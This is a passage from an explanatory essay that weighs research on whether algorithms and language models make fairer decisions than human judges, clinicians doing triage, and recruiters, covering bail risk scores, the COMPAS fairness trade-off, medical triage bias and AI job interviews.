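In the car accident case, "correct" means that the decision matched the researchers' reading of the law. This is a reasonable test of the fixed rule, since everyone can find out where an accident happened. It is less convincing for the looser standard, which asks judges to weigh several connections to each state. *Silicon Formalism* makes this concession itself, saying that a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion that the standard allows. (Many of the judges who were supposed to apply the standard seem to have applied the older, fixed rule anyway.)

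A model can also seem more reliable on the law than it is. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, 2025) found that changing a question's format could lead language models to very different interpretations of legal language, and that their answers matched human judgments only weakly or moderately. GPT-5's perfect score comes from one dispute, which researchers had published three years before the model came out, so its training text may have included a discussion of the answer. The judges had only 50 minutes and no law clerks, who normally help them with such points.

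Posner asked a lecture audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, and that this story may differ from what really influences judges. He objected that the reasons a model gives may not be the reasons for its decision. The same was true of the judges in the war-crimes experiment, whose written reasons left out the fact that best predicted their rulings.

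Some judges do not see themselves as free to depart from the law. Norton, chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, told Rapoport that if the law and evidence compel a decision that sets a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." She might add a footnote urging a higher court to reconsider. This approach is still formalist, and a language model could be told to do the same.

GPT-5's result is strong evidence that a model can apply a known legal rule more consistently than busy judges do. It is weaker evidence about sentencing, where judges are meant to consider remorse, hardship and the defendant's history. Horvat's remorse is irrelevant to whether he is guilty, but in many legal systems a model would be wrong to ignore it when deciding his sentence.

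### Predicting who will reoffend

Bail decisions, unlike sentences, have an outcome that researchers can check. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and a released defendant either returns to court and stays out of trouble or does not. Many American courts give judges a risk score to help with this decision. Two of the best-known tools are COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors.

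Pretrial risk tools predict better than chance, but not very well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, reports that six of them had AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a random person who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1.

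To find out whether judges do any better, researchers have to solve what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the selective label problem. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. The defendant might look identical on paper to those who were released, but the judge may have noticed something worrying that the record leaves out.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial solution in 2018, using bail cases from New York City. Courts there assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were stricter than others. Lenient judges released the kind of people strict judges jailed, so the researchers could learn from those cases how many of these people would have offended or missed court. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions. They also chose a setting where the law required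 judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Otherwise a judge might reasonably have jailed someone for another reason, and the decision would have looked like a mistake when compared with the algorithm's.

In the simulation, following the algorithm could have reduced crime (measured mainly by missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities could have fallen at the same time.

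The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Anger or fear about a serious charge could produce this pattern, but so could a calm belief that the current charge best predicts what someone will do. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who co-wrote *Noise*, suggests that judges give the charge too much weight because it comes to mind so easily.

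Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behavior. Following this model's predictions reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did. Like other classifiers trained on past rulings, the model reproduced the judges' consistent habits but little of their variation from one decision to the next, including any variation caused by mood. This is about as close as the bail research comes to showing what removing the effect of judges' moods might achieve, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing that effect.

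Later work supports using algorithms in some cases more clearly than replacing judges entirely. Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm in the cases where they made these mistakes improved outcomes. Whether replacing judges in every case would help depended on how much the public minds jailing people compared with releasing people who offend.

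Kleinberg's algorithm was also more complex than the simple point systems most courts use. It combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations on whether to demand cash bail with the decisions of judges acting alone. The tool's recommendations were harsher and more often wrong about who would reoffend.

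### What do judges do with a score?

Nearly every court that uses a risk score lets judges override it, so the score's effect depends on when they do.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, where a score identified lower-risk offenders whom judges might keep out of prison. Judges often ignored the recommendation, and its influence declined over time. They were more lenient than it recommended with some defendants, depending on age, marital status and employment. Race also predicted departures from the recommendation, but these led to longer sentences for Black defendants. The study's simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the score, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

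An override can be hard to evaluate when the defendant is young. Youth usually raises a defendant's risk score because young people reoffend more often, but judges often see it as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides the score for a 19-year-old may assess the risk correctly but think 19-year-olds are less to blame, whereas no similar reason justifies the racial pattern.

Alex Albright found a similar problem in Kentucky. A 2011 law there made release without a cash payment the default for people whose scores were low or moderate. Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. Someone checking only the algorithm would not have noticed this difference.

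Some judges improve on the algorithm when they override it. In the 2023 version of their study of 62 bail judges, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about 10% did so, while most of the rest did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The successful judges used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the case report. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well.

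If courts could identify the better judges in advance, this would be a good reason to let only them override the score. It gives little support for telling all judges to trust their instincts. It also doesn't show that the unsuccessful judges were emotional, since an out-of-state address is unlikely to provoke strong feelings.

The first randomized field trial of such a score found no clear benefit. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in each of 1,891 cases. Judges who saw it followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but they made no fewer mistakes about who would reoffend than judges who did not see it. The result was similar for men and women and across racial groups. The trial could have missed a small effect. If the cases were split evenly between the two groups and about 30% of defendants had the measured outcome, chance alone could easily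 have produced a difference of three or four percentage points.

An earlier pooled analysis of 22 studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomized trial deserves more weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing. They also see little sign of the automation bias that worried Chatziathanasiou, at least in the few American courts that researchers have studied closely. Judges there were more likely to disregard the scores than to follow them without thinking.

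The potential gain from algorithms is therefore much larger in simulations than in courtrooms, partly because courts use weaker tools and partly because judges override them. The Public Safety Assessment performed poorly on its own, which suggests that removing judges would not always help, though a supporter of algorithms could reasonably blame judges for their part in the difference.

### Why can't one score satisfy every idea of fairness?

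Even if judges followed an algorithm perfectly and emotion played no part in their decisions, people would still disagree about what it means for the algorithm's scores to treat two groups fairly. Several sensible definitions of fairness conflict with each other.

The dispute became famous in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, and both claims can be true of the same scores.

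Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In group A, 50% will reoffend, and in group B, 20% will. The score labels some people in each group "high risk" and meets two standards of equal treatment. First, 60% of the people labeled high risk in each group go on to reoffend, so the label indicates the same risk in both groups. Second, the score labels 60% of those who will reoffend in each group as high risk, so it is equally good at finding them.

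In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and the score flags 300 of them. These 300 are 60% of everyone it flags in the group, so it flags 500 people in all. The other 200 are false alarms, which make up 40% of the 500 people in the group who will not reoffend.

In group B, 200 people will reoffend and the score flags 120 of them. It must flag 200 people in all, so 80 of the 800 people who will not reoffend are flagged, a false alarm rate of 10%. Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

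The general formula is

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *t* is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, and *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend. To derive it, start with a group of one unit. The correct flags are *pt*. Dividing by *v* gives all the flags, so the false alarms are *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing these by the non-reoffenders, 1 − *p*, gives the formula.

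In the example, *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, so only *p*/(1 − *p*) differs. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which produces the fourfold gap. The gap would disappear if both groups reoffended at the same rate, or if every flagged person reoffended, which doesn't happen with any real tool.

A designer who wants to bring group A's false alarms down to 10% has to give up one of the other standards:

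| Group and approach | People flagged | Flagged people who reoffend | Reoffenders flagged | Non-reoffenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 200 | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Group A, original score | 500 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Group A, more certainty needed for a flag | 350 | 86% | 60% | 10% |
| Group A, fewer reoffenders caught | 125 | 60% | 15% | 10% |

The third row would require a more accurate tool for group A, which may not exist. Without one, a stricter cutoff would usually flag fewer reoffenders as well. In the fourth row, a flag has the same meaning in both groups, but the tool doesn't flag 425 of group A's 500 reoffenders. Any of their victims who also belong to group A might not consider this fair.

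The same arithmetic applies to judges, because they also divide people into those they treat as dangerous and those they don't when they decide whom to jail. Even a judge with no prejudice would face the same conflict if the groups' reoffending rates differed. An algorithm at least makes the resulting inequalities easy to calculate, so legislators can argue about which one to accept. Nobody makes that choice openly when a hundred judges each use their own unstated standards.

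But the reoffending rates may be wrong, because courts usually record rearrests or convictions, not crimes. If the two groups reoffended equally often but police patrolled group A's neighborhoods more heavily, the score would treat people in group B as safer because the police caught fewer of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in predictions of missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

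### Do people think such courts are fair?

Defendants and voters may reject an algorithm's decision even if it scores well on every measure. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia described a "human-AI fairness gap", in which people see a procedure as less fair when a machine decides. They found that a hearing and an understandable decision could narrow the gap.

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), presented at the European Conference on Information Systems, found the same gap in a smaller experiment. Each of the 264 participants was told that a legal decision came from a human, an AI, or both, and rated its fairness. The AI judge scored significantly lower on procedural fairness (how the decision was reached) and interactional fairness (how the people involved were treated). Ratings of the hybrid were close to those of the human.

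Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested hybrids on a much larger scale. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation. The experiment also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar notice in the Dutch law journal NJB.

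Adding a human eliminated the gap overall, even when the review was minimal. The gap disappeared among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among Black liberals. The published abstract doesn't explain this difference. People who distrust the courts may be less reassured by hearing that a judge has checked the result, in which case a token review would do the least to satisfy those most worried about bias.

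The participants in these experiments judged whether a decision seemed fair when their own freedom was not at stake. None were asked to choose between an algorithm and an angry or exhausted judge, so the results can't show how firmly people would keep preferring a human in that case.

Participants gave the hybrid credit for having a human in charge, without requiring evidence that this person would catch mistakes. In bail courts, however, judges who override a score after careful review often make the result worse, though a few improve it. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. If a court gave its judges thirty seconds to approve each recommendation, most of the public might find this as fair as a full human decision.

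## Do algorithms choose between patients more fairly than clinicians under strain?

Triage means ranking patients by urgency, or by how much treatment would help them, when staff cannot treat everyone at once. In American emergency departments, a nurse usually gives each new patient a number from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Triage is much harder after a disaster. When a gunman fired on a Las Vegas concert in October 2017, one nearby hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds, according to Smith, Bedoya and colleagues in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (2025), and a small team had to decide whom to treat first.

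Ranking patients by urgency can produce a different order from ranking them by how much treatment would help. The patient closest to death may be beyond saving, and a surgeon might have saved two others in the hour spent on him. Somebody has to decide whether urgency or benefit matters more before an algorithm can rank patients.

The emotional argument takes several forms in medicine. A doctor at the end of a long shift may be too exhausted to notice a warning sign. She may fight for a patient she has looked after all week, although a stranger in the corridor has a better chance of surviving. She may take less trouble over a patient who insults her, or put off refusing someone a ventilator because the refusal would distress her. A computer program has no favorite patients, and people credit such programs with freedom from bias more often than they credit humans, according to *Who should decide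 how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*

### Difficult patients

There is fairly good evidence that a patient's behavior can cause doctors to make mistakes. In *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) gave eight written cases to 74 internal medicine residents (doctors still in training). Each case had two versions with identical medical facts, one in which the patient behaved neutrally and one in which the patient was difficult. Each resident diagnosed four cases with neutral patients and four with difficult ones.

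On a scale from 0 to 1, the residents' average accuracy was 0.51 for neutral patients and 0.41 for difficult ones. They spent about the same time on both, but they remembered slightly fewer of the difficult patients' clinical findings (29.8%, compared with 32.5%) and more of their behavior (25.5%, compared with 17.9%). The researchers concluded that coping with the behavior had used up attention the residents needed for the diagnosis. The drop in accuracy is better established than this explanation, since a resident who has settled on the wrong disease may also forget the findings that don't fit it.

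A companion experiment, *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?* (Schmidt, Van Gog and colleagues, 2017), found a drop of the same size. The 63 family practice residents scored 0.64 for diagnostic accuracy with neutral patients and 0.54 with difficult ones, whom they also liked less. Their overall accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.68 when they went back over the cases and reflected on them deliberately. This gain was nearly as large as the drop caused by difficult behavior, but reflection helped with both kinds of patient, so it may not have closed the gap.

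Rudeness can harm patients even when it has nothing to do with them. *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice* describes a simulated operation in which the surgeon was either polite or rude to the nurses before the patient began to bleed internally. Of the anesthesiology residents who worked with the polite surgeon, 91% handled the emergency well enough to pass, compared with 64% of those who watched the rude one.

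The doctors in these experiments worked with written or simulated patients and did not have to choose between patients. But a missed diagnosis can easily put someone in the wrong place in the queue.

Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, later gave the same cases to ChatGPT. When the patients were difficult, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.50 on the first set and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the second. That is one more wrong answer in eight cases and one more in six, so the estimates are rough, but they provide no evidence that the model was more resistant than the residents. The researchers suggest that the model treated the behavior as a possible symptom, which it sometimes is, since low blood sugar can make people aggressive.

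ChatGPT did better in another test. Residents who had just considered a similar-looking case with a different disease lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, whereas ChatGPT's accuracy did not change. The distraction in this test came from outside the case, while the one that affected ChatGPT was part of the patient's own story. An algorithm that reads such stories may therefore protect patients more reliably from the effects of a doctor's bad day than from the effects of their own rudeness.

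### Moving the decision away from the bedside

Hospitals can keep a doctor's attachment to her patient from influencing triage without using an algorithm. When they feared running out of ventilators in 2020, many planned to have a triage officer or a small committee decide who would get one, instead of the treating doctor. The triage officer would usually be a senior clinician with no patients of their own on the list.

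In *The Toughest Triage* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2020), Truog, Mitchell and Daley argued for triage committees. The treating doctor could keep arguing for her patient, and she would not have to disconnect the ventilator herself if the committee withdrew it. Under a similar procedure in New York State's earlier 2015 guidelines, the treating doctor sends the clinical facts to a triage officer, who ranks patients largely by a score for how badly their organs are failing. Staff repeat the assessment after 48 and 120 hours, and patients of equal priority are selected at random.

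The officer can still be exhausted, and the distress of refusing treatment moves to the committee. An officer who never meets the patients may also miss something that the score leaves out. Distance from patients does not correct a bad score either. Ashana and colleagues found in 2021 that the organ-failure score in many of these plans overestimated the risk of death among Black patients. A calm committee that relied on it would have given some of them too low a priority.

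Even so, a committee would provide part of the benefit supporters expect from an algorithm, so a hospital should compare the algorithm with the committee as well as with the bedside doctor.

### Copying a trusted medic

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has tried a different approach. Its In the Moment program deals with decisions on which experts disagree, such as battlefield triage, and tests whether people will hand them over to an algorithm that decides as they would. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues describe the method in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (2025):

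1. **Measure the medic.** A medic works through short scenarios with no agreed answer. One attribute is how strongly she tries to save the most lives. A medic who scores high might treat several moderately injured soldiers before one who is close to death. The researchers record a distribution of her choices rather than a single score, because nobody leans the same way every time.
2. **Build the algorithm.** One version is a language model that the researchers steer with instructions and examples. Another looks up past decisions by medics with a similar profile. In the system that Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes, a language model rates how far each option expresses each attribute, and simple arithmetic picks the option closest to the target.
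3. **Score the match.** The researchers calculate how far the algorithm's distribution of choices differs from the medic's.
4. **Test delegation.** The medic sees the decisions of unnamed decision-makers, without knowing that they are AI, and rates how far she trusts them and would delegate to them.

The third step uses a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* is the medic's distribution, *Q* is the algorithm's and *M* is the average of the two, then

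divergence = H(*M*) − ½[H(*P*) + H(*Q*)]

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. For probabilities *p*, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*. Averaging two identical distributions adds no unpredictability, so the divergence is 0. If the two never overlap, it is 1. Take a simplified case in which the medic treats the larger group first 80% of the time. An algorithm that does so 60% of the time has a divergence of about 0.03 from her, and one that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of about 0.28.

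The first structured test, with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, found no significant link between a closer match and trust. The researchers then shortened the scenarios and added estimates of each casualty's injuries and chances. In the next study, a closer match predicted trust and delegation for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not for the one about patients' later quality of life. After the researchers changed how they scored the attributes, a closer match predicted trust and delegation for both. This last finding needs a new test because they changed the scoring after seeing the weak result.

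Later results were more favorable. Smith and colleagues found that 263 civilians without medical training trusted an AI more when it had made the same choices as they had. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When they had to choose, the staff preferred an AI matched to them over an unadjusted one 85% of the time. But the correlation between match and trust was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

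British medics tried the system in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, by the UK defense ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, staff first measured each medic's priorities at a desk and then in virtual reality. The medics reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with their own, and learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. The results were not yet available when Dstl described the trial in March 2026.

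In the Moment doesn't try to make triage neutral. Among other attributes, McVay and her co-authors measured how much a medic favors members of her own unit and how much she lowers the priority of patients who are to blame for what happened. If she favors her comrades, an algorithm well matched to her will favor them too, though it has none of the loyalty that made her do so.

*ALIGN* (2025), a paper on software for steering language models, gives the example of a thief who is more seriously injured than the other patient. The unadjusted model treats the thief first because of his injuries. Matching it to a medic who cares a great deal about blame could reverse that choice. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes models that researchers steered toward the high or low end of six attributes, including fairness. A developer can therefore aim for less fairness as easily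 as for more. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which an army treats the wounded, so a military medic is not supposed to act on some of the human preferences that a model could be matched to.

Copying a medic's choices could still help when she is exhausted. If the researchers measure her choices when she is rested, the algorithm can apply the same priorities after she has been awake for thirty hours. This might remove some of the noise in her decisions but keep her bias. The program's main measure would not reveal that bias, because a medic who favors her own unit will probably trust an algorithm that does the same.

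### When cost stands in for need

The best-known unfair medical algorithm is commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as additional nursing and appointments. Its unfairness involved neither emotion nor data on race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the software using the records of about 50,000 patients at one large hospital.

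The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it used past insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is related to need because sick people generally use more care. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. If two women are equally ill, but one has $9,000 in bills and the other has $7,000 because she can't get time off work to see a specialist, an accurate prediction of cost will rank the first woman higher.

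Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. If the software had selected equally sick patients from both groups, the share of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and his co-authors worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

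Doctors' feelings could affect the scores through patients' records, as a police officer's anger can affect a risk score. If doctors order fewer tests for patients they dislike, those patients will cost less, and software that predicts cost will give them lower scores.

### Language models and the patient's background

Language models can vary their advice with a patient's background even when nobody has chosen a bad proxy for need. In a paired-case test, researchers give a system two versions of a case that differ in one irrelevant detail and count how often its decision changes. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 used this approach. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected 1.7 million recommendations.

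The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. They also more often sent patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

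The effects on triage itself were small. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, a first version of the study with 500 cases, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) found significant differences in urgency, of about 3%, for only two of the nine models. The differences in mental health advice were much larger. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for patients described as homeless than for the same patients with no background given.

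Some of these differences are harder to judge than the income gap in scans. Homelessness raises the risk of some illnesses, so a doctor might reasonably consider it. A patient's sexuality is much less obviously relevant to something like a sprained ankle. Giving one patient extra urgency can also harm others by moving them down the queue.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

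*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changed patients' gender in cases given to five models. Some models treated men and women almost alike overall, but could still treat them differently within a racial group. The bias against women was concentrated among older patients, which does not match the pattern in human emergency care. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will have the biases its staff know to look for. According to the paper, a changed answer does not prove harm, because the test did not track what happened to patients.

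ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026, showed a different pattern in a test with 60 cases, each in 16 variations, described in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. Race and gender had no significant effect, but the tool was much more likely to give less urgent advice when someone in the case played down the symptoms, which can mislead a doctor too. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7, which would turn a 10% chance of less urgent advice into about 57%.

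The same study's most quoted result was that the tool's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to the study, points out that this means 33 of 64 answers, all about four written cases of either asthma or a complication of diabetes. Those cases are too narrow a basis for a general failure rate. The reply also found that the test's format affects how often a model fails.

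### What would count as fairer triage?

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates each triage decision into an estimate of the chance that the patient needs emergency care and a value judgment about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily.

Let *p* be the chance of an emergency, and suppose that missing one is *r* times as bad as a needless referral. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of *pr*, and referring her has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is better when *pr* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means

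*p* > 1/(1 + *r*)

If missing an emergency is nine times as bad, the doctor should refer anyone with more than a 10% chance of having one.

Feelings can distort a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk or the threshold at which the doctor acts. An exhausted doctor may put the risk at 5% when it is 20%. A doctor who dislikes her patient may estimate the risk correctly but wait until it reaches 30% before acting. Triage is fairer if the estimates are accurate for every group of patients and the same threshold applies to everyone. When a model changes its advice because of a patient's background, a paired-case test reveals the change but not whether it came from the estimate or the threshold.

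The studies measured different parts of this:

| Evidence | Standard of comparison | Did clinicians take the same test? |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptive patients | Confirmed diagnosis | Yes, 137 residents |
| In the Moment | A particular medic's priorities | Yes, but the medics' own choices set the standard |
| Software that predicted cost | Patients' actual illnesses | No |
| Nine language models, later GPT-5 | The same case without the patient's background | No |
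| ChatGPT Health | Urgency agreed by three doctors | No |

Only the disruptive-patient studies tested doctors and a model on the same cases and checked both against the right answer. The doctors and the model were about equally accurate overall. Human triage also has disparities, and *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) cites several studies of them. So a model whose urgency ratings shift by 3% with a patient's race could still be fairer than the nurse it replaced. To find out, researchers would have to give nurses the same pairs of cases, ideally at both the start and the end of a night shift.

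## Are AI interviewers and screeners fairer to job applicants?

Researchers have compared recruiters with a commercial AI tool that scored the same job interviews, and found that the recruiters' scores drifted over the course of the day while the AI's did not. But employers can also use AI to screen CVs, conduct interviews or decide whom to hire, and a result about scoring interviews is weak evidence about those stages. A fair interviewer doesn't help an applicant whose CV a biased filter has already rejected. Applicants may not even know at which stage AI evaluated them. Of the 1,919 online participants in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 75% said that AI had evaluated them before, and another 13% were not sure.

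### When AI asks the questions

The largest experiment on interviewing is in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

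The voice agent, called Anna, said at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, with questions about work experience, career goals and willingness to work shifts, and it could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer. The experiment changed how recruiters got their information, but the AI made no recommendations, so this was not a hybrid procedure in the usual sense.

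| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The company's recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 61% predicted the AI's interviews would be worse than human ones, and only 15% predicted more offers.

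One possible explanation is that the recruiters judged the AI group more leniently. They knew who had conducted each interview, and they gave the AI's interviews slightly higher marks than their own (2.01 against 1.90 out of 3). But if they had lowered their standards, the extra recruits should have been worse employees. Instead, among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were slightly more likely than those in the human group to start the job (73% against 69%) and to still be there after a month (60% against 57%).

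Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. The median AI interview covered nine of 14 possible topics, and the median human interview covered five. Part of that gap arose because recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early when the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office. The AI did this in about 7% of its interviews. In the newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the AI's advantage to "controlled variance", meaning that its interviews were more consistent with one another but still adapted to the applicant. On this account, the AI reduced the noise in the evidence that recruiters judged. Either a recruiter's bad mood or a habit of skipping questions could add to that noise.

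More offers are good for applicants, but they don't show that the process was fair. In a follow-up survey, applicants rated the two kinds of interview as about equally fair. However, 3.30% of the AI group said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of the human group. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about 10 people, since 22 applicants in the human group reported discrimination and about 12 would have done so at the AI group's rate. Only 14% of recipients completed the survey. PSG took no part in the analysis, though Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

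### When AI scores the answers

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied the next stage. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and asked most applicants to record answers to five standard questions. A widely used AI tool scored 1,019 of these interviews for qualities such as communication and composure, using only the transcripts. Four professional recruiters scored the recordings by the same criteria, without knowing that an AI was also scoring the interviews.

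The recruiters' first impressions seemed to influence their later scores. Their scores for the first answer correlated at more than 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Some applicants are good at everything, but the recruiters' scores for later answers added almost nothing to predictions of who would find a job, whereas the AI's improved those predictions. The recruiters also avoided the ends of the scale. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, and so many applicants tied that the cutoff for the top tenth was the same as for the top quarter.

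The result closest to the argument about moody judges is that the recruiters' scores varied with the time of day. They were low in the late morning, rose around midday and rose again in the evening. Avery and colleagues cite the Israeli parole study as an earlier example, but their own study avoids that study's main flaw because the recruiters got the interviews in random order. As a check, they compared the AI's scores for the same interviews by the hour at which a recruiter had judged them. Those scores stayed flat across the day, so the evening rise was not due to better applicants. The recruiters' scores also became worse at predicting who would find a job as the day went on.

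Still, four recruiters are a small sample, and nobody measured their moods. A recruiter who is more generous at six in the evening may be tired, cheerful or in a hurry. Relying on first impressions and avoiding extreme scores are not obviously emotional.

To find out whose scores were more accurate, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. An increase of one standard deviation in the AI's score went with a 7-point increase in the chance of having a new job or role. The same increase in the recruiters' score went with a 4-point increase, which shrank to 1 point when the analysis included both scores. These results favor the AI only modestly. Its scores explained just 2% of the variation in who got a new job, and the gap between the AI and the recruiters was significant only at the lenient 10% level. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies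 were using the same interview platform, so some applicants may have found work partly because the same software gave them a high score at another company.

The AI and the recruiters also favored different people:

| Group | Share of everyone scored | Share of recruiters' top tenth | Share of AI's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 42% |
| Underrepresented minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic applicants) | 32% | 30% | 42% |

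The recruiters' shortlist resembles the applicant pool more closely than the AI's does, so this table doesn't prove that the AI was fairer. The AI's list could still be the better one if women and minority applicants gave better answers. It also counts in the AI's favor that its scores predicted later jobs about equally well for men and women, and for minority and other applicants.

In this comparison, the recruiters saw or heard the applicants, while the AI had only their words, so some of the gap may come from reactions to faces and voices. A company could test this by giving its recruiters only transcripts. The AI's developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. Like other trained classifiers, it could have learned any prejudice that most of those experts shared.

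### Does AI assessment attract women or put them off?

An unbiased assessment only helps people who finish applying. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a web developer job and told some applicants that AI would evaluate them and others that a hiring team would. Men were more likely than women to complete the application, but this gap was 36% smaller when applicants expected AI evaluation, because more women and fewer men finished. Surveys suggested that the women were partly responding to the bias they expected from human evaluators.

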